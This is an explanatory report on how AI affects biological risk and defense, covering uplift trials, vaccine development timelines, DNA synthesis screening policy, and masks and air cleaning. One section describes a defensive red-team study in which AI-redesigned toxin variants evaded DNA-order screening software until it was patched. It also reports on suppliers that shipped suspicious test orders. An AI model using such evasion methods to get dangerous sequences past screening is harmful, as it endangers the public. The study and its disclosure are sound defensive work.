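The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to each side. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends so much on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of beginners managed it using only the internet, which supports Brent and McKelvey. But only about 6% of all participants completed the whole core sequence, even in a laboratory equipped for them. The know-how for any single task may be easier to acquire than skeptics think, but completing a long chain of tasks remains a serious obstacle.

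The other main disagreement is about motive. Batalis can point to decades in which a great many trained people have attacked almost nobody. Olvera's doubt that AI has made biological weapons more attractive than other weapons supports the same view. Alarmed experts reply that a record from a time when few people had the skills can't predict what will happen once they are common. Both arguments are reasonable, but the table of attempts shows why neither settles the matter. Going from 50 capable people to a million multiplies the expected number of attempts by 20,000, an increase far too large for any estimate of motive to offset with confidence.

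So far, AI does not appear to have greatly increased the number of people capable of a biological attack. Transformer notes that no real AI-enabled biological attack has occurred, and the best trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners. The case for concern about trained groups is stronger, since Anthropic expects its most capable model to help them significantly if its safeguards are absent. But that is a developer's judgment about its own product, and no public trial has measured the effect.

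The Federation of American Scientists warns policymakers not to assume that a model's impressive answers will lead to results in a laboratory, or that today's bottlenecks will hold. It proposes a permanent capacity to test AI's effect on biological tasks quickly and repeatedly, under conditions closer to real use. Researchers would publish the main findings and share the sensitive details only with selected people. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models and participants who have a year or two of laboratory training would address the largest gap in the evidence.

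## Can AI speed up vaccines, treatments and detection enough?

When a new disease starts to spread, people have to notice the outbreak, identify the pathogen, design a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to patients. So far AI has helped most with design, which is often the shortest stage. The later stages depend on volunteers, factories and health workers.

### What faster design would have saved during COVID-19

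Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Two days later the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine against it. Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, genetic instructions that make the body's own cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, so aiming it at a new virus means rewriting the instructions. Reaching the public took most of a year:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the total |
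|---|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 to 13 | 2 | 0.6% |
| First batch and early laboratory tests | January 13 to March 16 | 63 | 18% |
| Human trials, up to the first result on protection | March 16 to November 16 | 245 | 72% |
| Final data and US review | November 16 to December 18 | 32 | 9% |

Britain authorized the other early mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, almost eleven months after the sequence came out.

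If a stage takes a share p of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, the total time falls by:

p × (1 − 1/s)

If design takes 5% of development time, making it instant saves only that 5%. Instant design would have saved Moderna two days, while halving the time spent on human trials would have saved about four months.

Trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease. Moderna's first estimate of how well its Covid-19 vaccine worked came from 95 infections among about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom had received a placebo. AI can help researchers choose places where the virus is spreading and analyze the data sooner, but they still have to wait for infections to occur. Delivery took even longer than testing. A year after the first Covid-19 authorization, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

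Designing a vaccine is usually harder than the two-day figure suggests. Researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which part of the virus to target. A better design tool could save far more time on a virus like HIV, for which decades of work have not produced an effective vaccine.

Better designs could also save time by failing less often. If developers test one candidate at a time in eight-month trials, raising the success rate from one in four to one in two cuts the average time to find a working candidate from 32 months to 16. Funders can get much of the same benefit by paying to test several candidates at once, as they did for COVID-19.

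### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, an international effort that grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose of its COVID-19 vaccine 65 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. At that speed, only 35 days would be left for trials and review.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the goals for the first 100 days after a pandemic threat is declared. By day 100, regulators should have approved an accurate rapid test and authorized a first set of treatments and a vaccine for emergency use, and the vaccine should be ready for production at scale. The 100 days don't include the time the disease spreads before the declaration or the time needed to vaccinate people afterwards. A contagious disease could keep spreading throughout,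 so people would need other protection in the meantime.

The plan depends on doing most of the work before an outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, lists the requirements in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. Scientists must already have studied the most threatening virus families and built vaccine technologies that they can adapt to a new target. Trial sites must be ready to open, regulators able to move quickly, and money available at once.

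In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged the target still out of reach in many areas. Excluding COVID-19 and two diseases newly added to its list, research funding for priority diseases had fallen by 29% in the 2024 financial year. Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later phase of human trials since its previous scorecard. Funding for adaptable technologies had risen by 21%, but most of that money came from the US government, which in August 2025 canceled 22 mRNA projects worth up to $500 million.

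### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The mission faced a test on May 17, 2026, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. Scientists had known about it since 2007, but no vaccine or treatment for it was licensed.

The response started late. Ars Technica (2026) reports that delayed detection let the virus spread out of control. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) links a "critical detection gap" to GeneXpert, a widely used testing system.

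Design and manufacture were then quick. The University of Oxford adapted the technology behind its COVID-19 vaccine and took a Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine candidate from concept to its first human trial in eight weeks. By late July the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, according to The Nation Thailand's *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial* (2026).

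But on August 25, day 100, there was still no authorized vaccine, and CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) described the outbreak as "far from over". AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that on November 30 (day 197), researchers in Congo gave the Oxford vaccine to the first participants in a trial of whether it protects people. Even if AI had eliminated all eight weeks between concept and clinic, and nothing else had changed, the trial would have begun on about day 141.

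Congo had recorded 2,905 confirmed cases by July 22. By the end of November there had been more than 12,200 cases and 6,000 deaths, according to *Oxford-Serum Ebola Vaccine Becomes First Bundibugyo Shot to Begin Efficacy Testing* (Santhosh, 2026). The two counts may be based on different definitions of a case, but they suggest that about three-quarters of the cases came after the doses existed. Nobody knew in July whether the vaccine worked, and that will remain unknown until the trial produces results.

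A trial can start much faster when people have prepared for it. In Uganda in 2025, researchers were ready to test a vaccine against Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola virus, four days after health officials confirmed an outbreak. Zawya's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda* explains that they had written the trial plan and trained their teams during an outbreak in 2022, and the doses were already in the country. Preparation can't account for the whole difference between four days and Oxford's 197, because Oxford had to make a candidate vaccine first and Uganda's researchers already had one. Showing that a vaccine works also takes much longer than starting a trial.

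Congo had less help of this kind. Elizabeth Higgs worked in the US government division that helped run Ebola vaccine trials from 2014. She told WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026) that the division "is now gone". She thought it would already have mounted an emergency research response if the outbreak had happened two years earlier. Violence against health workers and the region's remoteness have also made the outbreak harder to contain.

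A lack of testing held up treatments more than a lack of ideas did. *Scientists Race to Test Treatments as Ebola Outbreak Widens* (Zimmer and Nolen, 2026) describes an antibody, MBP-134, that stops Bundibugyo infections in monkeys and has proved safe in early human trials. An American doctor who caught the virus recovered after receiving the antibody and an antiviral drug, but one recovery can't show whether either treatment helped. After 2007, scientists found several other drugs that showed promise in cells and animals. The virologist Thomas Geisbert said a large Bundibugyo outbreak had seemed unlikely, and scientists didn't develop the drugs further because the virus had caused only two small outbreaks and money was limited.

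Companies face the same problem. In Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine*, Rachael Bonawitz of CEPI says developers have no reliable market because outbreaks are rare and sporadic. CEPI committed more than $60 million to several Bundibugyo vaccine candidates after the outbreak began. Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, approved up to $40 million so that manufacturers could invest in production before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked.

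The 100 Days Mission promised a usable vaccine by day 100, but it missed that target for Bundibugyo, a virus that had been known for 19 years. In CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, deputy chief executive Aurélia Nguyen calls the outbreak a "real-world stress test" of the mission rather than a failure. That description is fair to the scientists who made a candidate vaccine in eight weeks.

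### What AI has designed so far

Claims about AI-designed medicine often mix computer predictions with laboratory results and human trials, which are very different kinds of evidence.

VaxSeer, a prediction program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends which flu strains a vaccine should target. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that VaxSeer's choices beat the WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. Nobody received a vaccine based on those choices, so the comparison doesn't show how many infections such a vaccine would have prevented. Scientists have also used structure-prediction tools to map surface proteins across the virus family that includes Zika, which could give vaccine designers new targets.

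Progress in the laboratory has been faster. According to an October 2026 essay in War on the Rocks by a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, about one in 1,000 newly designed proteins bound to their intended target with the best methods of 2022, compared with about half in 2025. A team testing 100 designs would have had roughly a 10% chance of finding even one success in 2022, but could expect about 50 in 2025. Binding matters for antibodies because they work by attaching to a virus. However, a protein that binds in a dish may still fail to stop an infection or turn out to be unsafe. Even MBP-134, which had good results in monkeys, needed a trial in patients.

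There is less evidence from people. In June 2026 researchers published the first human trial of pEVAC-PS, a vaccine intended to protect against the whole group of coronaviruses that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) calls it the first vaccine with an active component derived entirely from computer simulations to be tested in humans. It was safe at every dose, but the immune responses were modest and the vaccine still needs a phase 2 trial.

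The trial had 39 healthy volunteers, far too few to show that the vaccine prevents infection. By the 3/n rule of thumb, a side effect that occurs in up to about one person in 13 might also not have appeared. The University of Cambridge, which led the work, says the technology "could prevent future pandemics before they begin", and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says AI is cutting development "from years to months". Both claims go beyond the results so far.

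AI may eventually help with some of the slower stages. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced plans to phase out animal-testing requirements for antibodies and some other drugs, and encouraged developers to use computer models and miniature lab-grown organs instead. AI could also help design trials that change as results arrive. Neither would remove the need to test in people, and the Secretariat warns that models trained on incomplete data can fail when doctors most need them, against an unfamiliar virus.

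### Finding an outbreak sooner

Earlier detection helps every later stage, because the response starts when fewer people are infected. Most tests target a particular pathogen and can miss a related one. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

One way to detect an outbreak is to sequence samples from arriving travelers. Suppose a program samples 1,000 travelers a week and never misses an infection in those samples. If one traveler in 10,000 is infected, the program has about a 10% chance of finding a case that week. If one in 1,000 is infected, the chance is 63%. A program that sampled 10,000 travelers a week would reach 63% when only one in 10,000 was infected. If cases double every week, the larger program gives about 23 days of extra warning.

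Each wastewater sample covers far more people, but very little of its genetic material comes from any one pathogen. If the share is one fragment in 10 million, a laboratory that reads 100 million fragments can expect to find ten from the pathogen. If the disease were a hundredth as common, the laboratory would probably find none. AI can sort through the fragments and flag an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week, but it can't recognize a fragment that the laboratory never sequenced. Earlier warning therefore depends heavily on how much sampling and sequencing someone will pay for.

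The Belfer Center recommends an AI system that would combine data from wastewater, air, genetic and clinical monitoring in the United States, with better coverage of rural areas. It is unclear how many days of warning the system would add or how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Tracing an agent to its maker

If someone releases an engineered pathogen, an attribution program could help investigators find out who was responsible. The program compares the pathogen's sequence with a database of earlier designs and estimates which laboratory's work it most resembles. This can work because laboratories tend to reuse the same pieces of DNA and design habits. The method works best for laboratories whose designs are already in the database.

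Even an accurate program would produce mostly false alarms, because engineered outbreaks are so rare. If it examined samples from 10,000 outbreaks, one of them engineered, and wrongly flagged 1% of the natural ones, it would flag about 100 natural outbreaks along with the engineered one. A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate, and prosecutors would need other evidence to persuade a court.

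Attribution may deter attackers who expect to be punished, which makes it most useful against governments. It would do little to stop someone who plans to die in the attack or doesn't care about being caught.

### A released tool does not protect anyone by itself

In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience separates technologies that help attackers and defenders about equally from those that favor defense. He considers protein design neutral because people can use it to make a protein that blocks a disease or one that makes the disease worse. He thinks tools for detecting engineered sequences and tracing their source favor defense because they offer attackers no advantage.

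He argues that tools that help both sides equally are not enough when biology already favors attackers. If a tool saves each side a month of design work, the attacker can start a month sooner, but the defender still has to run trials, make doses and deliver them. A contagious pathogen spreads throughout that time.

The distinction is useful but less clear-cut than Moulange suggests. An attacker with access to a detection program might learn from it how to avoid notice, as Corsi and colleagues noted about tools that detect network intruders. So whether a tool favors defense can depend on who has access to it. Protein design also helps defenders more than he implies when it lets them work before an outbreak, since a vaccine that has already passed its early trials needs less work once the virus starts spreading.

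Moulange also argues that "the tool isn't the defence." Researchers often announce that a new model will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers need it, know about it or can fit it into their work. He recommends giving prototypes to the people who will use them, letting government experts use new models before the public does, and running randomized trials to measure how much the tools help. A trial could give an AI model to half of a group of vaccine teams and compare how long each half takes to produce a candidate that passes an agreed laboratory test.

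OpenAI has since provided some of the access Moulange asked for. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences research model, and on May 29 it launched a program that pays for vetted developers to use the model for defense. OpenAI is also extending access to selected US and allied government agencies, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help scientists choose promising countermeasures, and a Johns Hopkins laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes. CEPI gained access for its vaccine work, including on Ebola, 12 days after the WHO declared the emergency.

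A follow-up plan, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), covers countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and emergency planning. It acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories, clinics and public trust. OpenAI promises to measure whether its models improve defenders' results, but neither document contains such a measurement. CEPI's early access doesn't count as a success for AI until someone shows what the model contributed.

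The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, wants the government to support this kind of work directly. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in the commission's plan for defending against biological threats. The update calls for spending on disease surveillance, countermeasures and tools that distinguish natural sequences from ones designed by AI. The commission also wants design programs to mark their output so that investigators can trace it. Two of its recommendations address Moulange's complaint: giving federal departments secure access to the best models, and building datasets and training experts before a crisis. The update gives no budget or deadline for these measures.

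### Should defenders start with known viruses?

The October essay in War on the Rocks argues that the ability to counter known viruses is the "cornerstone" of defense against biological attacks that use AI. It notes that in the experiment with AI-designed phages, only designs at least 92% identical to an existing virus worked. On this view, AI can modify existing viruses but can't yet invent one from scratch, so preparing for natural pandemics would also cover much of the risk from AI.

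The Bundibugyo outbreak supports this argument, because a virus that scientists had known for almost two decades killed thousands of people before anyone had a proven vaccine. It also shows that calling a virus "known" can be misleading, because Bundibugyo is so different from the more common Ebola virus that doctors can't assume drugs for one will work against the other. The essay accepts that AI tools can already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses so that they evade current drugs. A stockpile made for today's viruses might fail against these altered ones, so defenders would also need vaccines that cover whole virus families or that they can quickly adapt.

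Developing these vaccines in advance would be expensive but possible. CEPI's program for the Oxford vaccine, which includes the first human trial, costs $8.6 million. A similar program for each of 100 known viruses would cost about $860 million. CEPI offered Moderna $50 million for a program that also covers preparation for manufacturing and large trials. At that price, the total for 100 viruses would be $5 billion, a little less than the $5.6 billion that the United States set aside for countermeasures in 2004. AI could lower these costs by reducing the number of failed designs.

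Whatever it costs, preparation has to start before an attack. Open-weight models have generally trailed frontier models by four to seven months, and the Bundibugyo response needed more than six months to begin testing whether its new vaccine worked. A defender who waits for an outbreak before using a better model will probably have used up the whole lead before protecting anyone. If candidates had already been through early trials, with doses in storage and trial teams in place, researchers could begin testing whether they work within days of an outbreak, as they did in Uganda.

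## Can DNA screening, masks and clean air stop what medicine cannot?

Vaccines and drugs arrive late in an outbreak caused by a new agent, because scientists have to identify the agent and then test a treatment or vaccine against it. DNA screening might stop an attack before it starts, because companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. If a disease does get out, respirators, air filters and germicidal light can slow its spread before anyone has identified it.

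### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts to prevent misuse to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

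In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his DNA company and others like it screen orders. Software compares each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They can't refuse every match, because vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences an attacker would want.

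This check works equally well whether the buyer learned biology from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, but it can't stop people who don't need to buy DNA. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the sender already worked with the bacteria, and no DNA supplier could have stopped him. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch.

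### A flaw that defenders found first

Screening DNA orders against known threats can catch a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one of those threats. In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, began investigating whether AI could redesign a toxic protein so that it kept its structure but screening software no longer recognized it. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that it could. They tested more than 70,000 AI-designed variants of 72 legally controlled proteins, working entirely on computers and making none of the DNA.

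One screening tool flagged only about 23% of the AI-designed toxin variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After most vendors updated their software, the tools flagged 72% on average and missed 28%. The 23% and 72% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single tool and the second is an average. The 28% overstates the remaining danger, because many of the variants would probably not work as toxins. Wittmann and colleagues report that the updates greatly improved detection of the variants more likely to work.

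The team kept the problem quiet for ten months while it prepared the updates. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the team borrowed emergency-response methods from cybersecurity and distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world before *Science* published the paper in October 2025. This is the closest biology has come to Project Glasswing, because defenders found a weakness, told the people who could fix it and withheld the details until a fix was out.

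However, the defenders had no capability lead. The AI design tools were open source, so an attacker could have run the same experiment. Everyone else was protected because nobody hostile seems to have thought of it, or at least to have got far with it, in those ten months. Software maintainers usually get 90 days of secrecy and increasingly can't count on even that. As more people use AI to look for gaps in screening, it will be harder to keep one secret for ten months.

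Because the flaw was in software, developers could fix it by updating the screening program and sending it to suppliers, without running a clinical trial or persuading the public to accept it. Defenders can therefore patch some weaknesses in biosecurity, and it makes sense to put as much of the defense as possible where they can do so.

Patched screening tools can still fall behind. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four updated tools a harder test, using short pieces of AI-designed sequences. Two held up without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. More reassuringly, a separate laboratory experiment on harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make a working protein that the updated software fails to recognize.

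Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve. A better screening program would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and would consider who is ordering and what else they have ordered. Several groups have started work on such programs, but none is ready for use. Until one is, suppliers, much like software maintainers, will have to keep installing updates as attackers' tools improve.

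### Who has to screen

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what it requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and DNA-making machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to do the following:

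- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders that it can't resolve
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also send test orders to see whether the screening works. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

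Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are outside the policy, so a supplier that sells only to them can ignore it. A later administration could also revise it without Congress's approval. NIST has much to do in little time, and Wang (2026) reports that the government has not given it enough money for the work, in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University still calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says the policy will make misuse harder but considers some of its key wording too vague.

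Other governments have mostly proposed rules or issued advice. The entries below for the European Union, New Zealand and Britain come from *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) and describe the position in June 2026.

| Place | Measure | Who must screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists |
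| United States | Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, still pending in mid-November | Suppliers generally, if Congress passes a law |
| European Union | European Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers generally, if it becomes law |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers generally, if it becomes law |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024 | Nobody, because compliance is voluntary |

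The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would also set up a program at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and extend the rules to resellers and to sales abroad.

In an open letter published on June 3, 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined others in calling on Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. Two American policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized the letter (Quartz, 2026). Its 69 signatories also ask suppliers to keep records of individual orders, according to a newsletter from the US biotechnology commission (NSCEB, 2026). These records could help investigators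 trace a purchase after an attack even if the screening software missed it.

The signatories argue that a lack of knowledge has kept weapons out of the wrong hands, and that AI may weaken this protection. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the passage to the White House three weeks later. Signatories from AI companies have an obvious interest in the request, because screening provides a second barrier when a model's safeguards fail, and another industry pays for it. But executives of American DNA companies signed too, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) points out. Their reasons are commercial as well as public-spirited. Gammack says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the sale.

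### Suppliers that let orders through

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without saying so, and a count of companies doesn't show what share of the world's orders those 69 handle. But the low number matters because an attacker can choose where to buy. Many suppliers in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and parts of Latin America work in countries with no rules on screening. Zakaria and colleagues think cost and unclear regulation explain the limited screening better than opposition does.

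Suppliers that screen orders may not screen them well. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised an alarm. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group whose members promise to screen. The test came before the November policy. Its results are a strong argument for having NIST check suppliers instead of trusting their promises.

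*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who places a dangerous order with a randomly chosen supplier then has a 72% chance of being caught. With three such orders, each to a different supplier, the chance of being caught at least once rises to 98%. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them without being caught.

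Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy will be hard to combine with certification, because honest scientists need to know which suppliers the government has approved, and anyone who can see that list can also work out who is missing from it. Covering every supplier would remove the problem, at least within one country.

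Foreign suppliers may follow American rules to keep American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the US market could spread screening more widely than diplomacy would. This is plausible for large exporters but less so for small companies that sell only in their own region. For these companies, Zakaria and colleagues would start with basic checks and cheap or subsidized software, because demanding the most advanced methods at once might lead suppliers to avoid screening altogether.

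Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, bypass the supplier's check. The new American policy requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But it applies only to new machines, and Gronvall worries about the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back or exchange them, but don't have to. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on making benchtop synthesizers secure.

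They also admit that screening might become less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they would put their money elsewhere. For now, it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for Britain and the EU in which the expected costs of doing nothing far exceed the cost of screening. Screening makes an attack harder mostly for a lone beginner with few contacts, and much less so for a state, which can make its own DNA.

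### How far transmission has to fall

An outbreak in which each case would infect three others shrinks only if transmission falls by more than two-thirds. Smaller reductions still help, and help much more as they approach that threshold. The table starts with 100 cases and assumes nothing else changes.

| Reduction in transmission | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round of infection | Rounds until new cases reach 100,000 |
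|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million | about 6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5,800 | about 17 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 620 | about 38 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 35 | never |

If each round of infection takes a week, halving transmission gains the defenders about 11 weeks. A 60% reduction gains almost 32, so the outbreak would take 38 weeks to reach 100,000 new cases a week. A 70% reduction would make the outbreak die out. Oxford's Ebola vaccine entered its trial of whether it protects people 28 weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, so a defense too weak to end an outbreak can still slow it enough for a vaccine to arrive in time.

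The reduction in transmission needed to stop an outbreak depends on the disease. Measles can infect about 15 people per case where nobody is immune, so stopping it would take a reduction of more than 93%. An attacker who can choose or alter the agent may be able to use one that spreads too easily for a given set of barriers to stop.

### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so the wearer breathes through the filter instead of around it. The American N95 standard requires the filter to stop at least 95% of the particles in a laboratory test. Loose surgical masks leak at the edges and protect less. Respirators filter both inhaled and exhaled air, unless they have an unfiltered exhalation valve. If two people wear masks that each let through a tenth of the virus, about a hundredth passes from one to the other.

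These figures describe the equipment's performance. The share of infections it prevents is usually much lower, because people take masks off to eat, wear them badly and rarely wear them at home. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of infections happen in workplaces, schools, shops and transport, and 40% at home. Respirators that prevented 95% of the infections in public places would reduce the total by 57%. Each case would still infect 1.3 people, so the outbreak would keep growing. If careless use lowered that 95% to 70%, each case would infect 1.7.

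In the careful version, reducing infections at home by 30% as well would bring the total reduction to 69%, just enough to stop the outbreak. Families might manage this by isolating sick relatives or cleaning the air. The result depends on the assumed share of infections that happen at home, which varies by disease and country, but it shows why equipment that works almost perfectly in a laboratory may not be enough by itself.

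Respirators may do the most good when given to essential workers. SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* argues that protecting health workers, first responders and other key staff would keep hospitals and vital services running while scientists develop a vaccine. These workers can also practice using the equipment, which the general public is unlikely to do.

Stockpiling respirators for workers would cost much less if the respirators were reusable. To protect 50 million workers for 100 days, a country would spend $10 billion on disposable respirators, assuming each worker uses two a day at $1 each. Reusable respirators with spare filters would cost $2 billion, assuming one $40 set per worker, and could be used again in the next emergency. Neither figure includes storage, replacing old stock or checking fit. A respirator that doesn't seal gives much less protection, and some people find it hard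 to breathe or work in a respirator for a whole shift.

### Filtered air and ultraviolet light

Cleaning the air protects everyone in a room without requiring them to do anything. In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of airborne virus depends on how fast an infected person adds it and how fast ventilation or filters remove it. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, a filter that provides the equivalent of four more changes an hour reduces the virus in the air to a third of its original level. A second filter of the same size helps less, reducing it to a fifth of the original level.

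A person sitting next to someone infectious benefits less from an air filter, because they may breathe in the virus before the filter can remove it. Filters also need electricity and replacement parts, and people switch off noisy ones. But filters can be bought now, have few safety risks, and remove some smoke and dust as well as germs.

Ultraviolet light can clean air by disabling germs. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure the skin and eyes, so builders put them inside air ducts or aim them above people's heads. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength and penetrates living tissue much less deeply, so it could shine directly on an occupied room and clean the air between people. SecureBio calls the technology promising, but it is the least proven of these defenses because the effects of years of daily exposure are hard to study and the lamps can produce ozone, a lung irritant that ventilation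 must remove.

It is harder to measure how many infections air cleaning prevents than how fast it kills germs in a test chamber. People who work in an office with clean air can still catch the disease at home or on a bus, so a trial in a few buildings may find little effect even if cleaning the air everywhere would have a large one. Chamber tests can overstate the benefit, because a lamp that kills 99% of the germs in a chamber might prevent only a small share of a town's infections if most people catch the disease in places without lamps.

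### Would this make biology defense-dominant?

Unlike most defenses that use AI, physical barriers don't require the defender to have the better model. An attacker with an equally good model still has to get a virus through the same filter. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), considers physical defenses against biological threats at a time when progress in biology may make pathogens easier to engineer. *The four pillars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there are too many possible weapons to prepare for individually, and proposes a defense that should work against even the most sophisticated of them. This defense combines protective equipment, buildings that block or kill germs, early warning that doesn't depend on knowing which agent to look for, and medicines developed quickly after an attack.

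The essay offers this as a hypothesis, and it has clear exceptions. Masks and air filters do little against a disease that mosquitoes carry. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so cleaner air would not have stopped the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026, although gloves, gowns and careful training protect health workers. A pathogen that persists throughout the environment would be even harder to stop.

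Timing matters as much as the equipment. Stockpiled respirators, like uninstalled software patches, protect no one. Someone must first notice the outbreak and hand them out, and by then a pathogen that spreads before it causes symptoms could have infected many people. Air cleaning that runs every day works from the first case, even if nobody knows there has been an attack.

The effect on the offense-defense balance again depends on the attacker's goal. Clean air and good masks could make a society a very difficult target for someone who wants a pandemic, since an airborne agent that would once have infected millions might die out after a few hundred cases. If the attacker wants to harm the people in one room, the same protections may reduce the number of victims but probably won't prevent the attack, because protecting every room well enough would cost far more than attacking one. Physical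 defenses could therefore make large airborne outbreaks defense-dominant if people installed them widely and used them properly. At today's level of preparation, they would mostly gain time for medicine.

### Who would pay in advance?

Most of the cost of these defenses comes before an attack that may never happen. An office owner who installs good filters pays for all of them, but much of the benefit goes to workers' families and other people the workers would have infected. Murphy and Stone describe the same problem in software, where companies don't bear all the harm their weak security causes.

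American public funding also leans toward medicine. Rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* reports that rules tie some of the federal medical countermeasures program's resources mainly to pharmaceuticals. Money that could buy reusable respirators may therefore go to drugs for particular agents, even when nobody knows which agent an attacker would use. Charities don't fully make up the difference. SecureBio has published reports on respirators and far-UVC but says it is not currently working on physical defenses.

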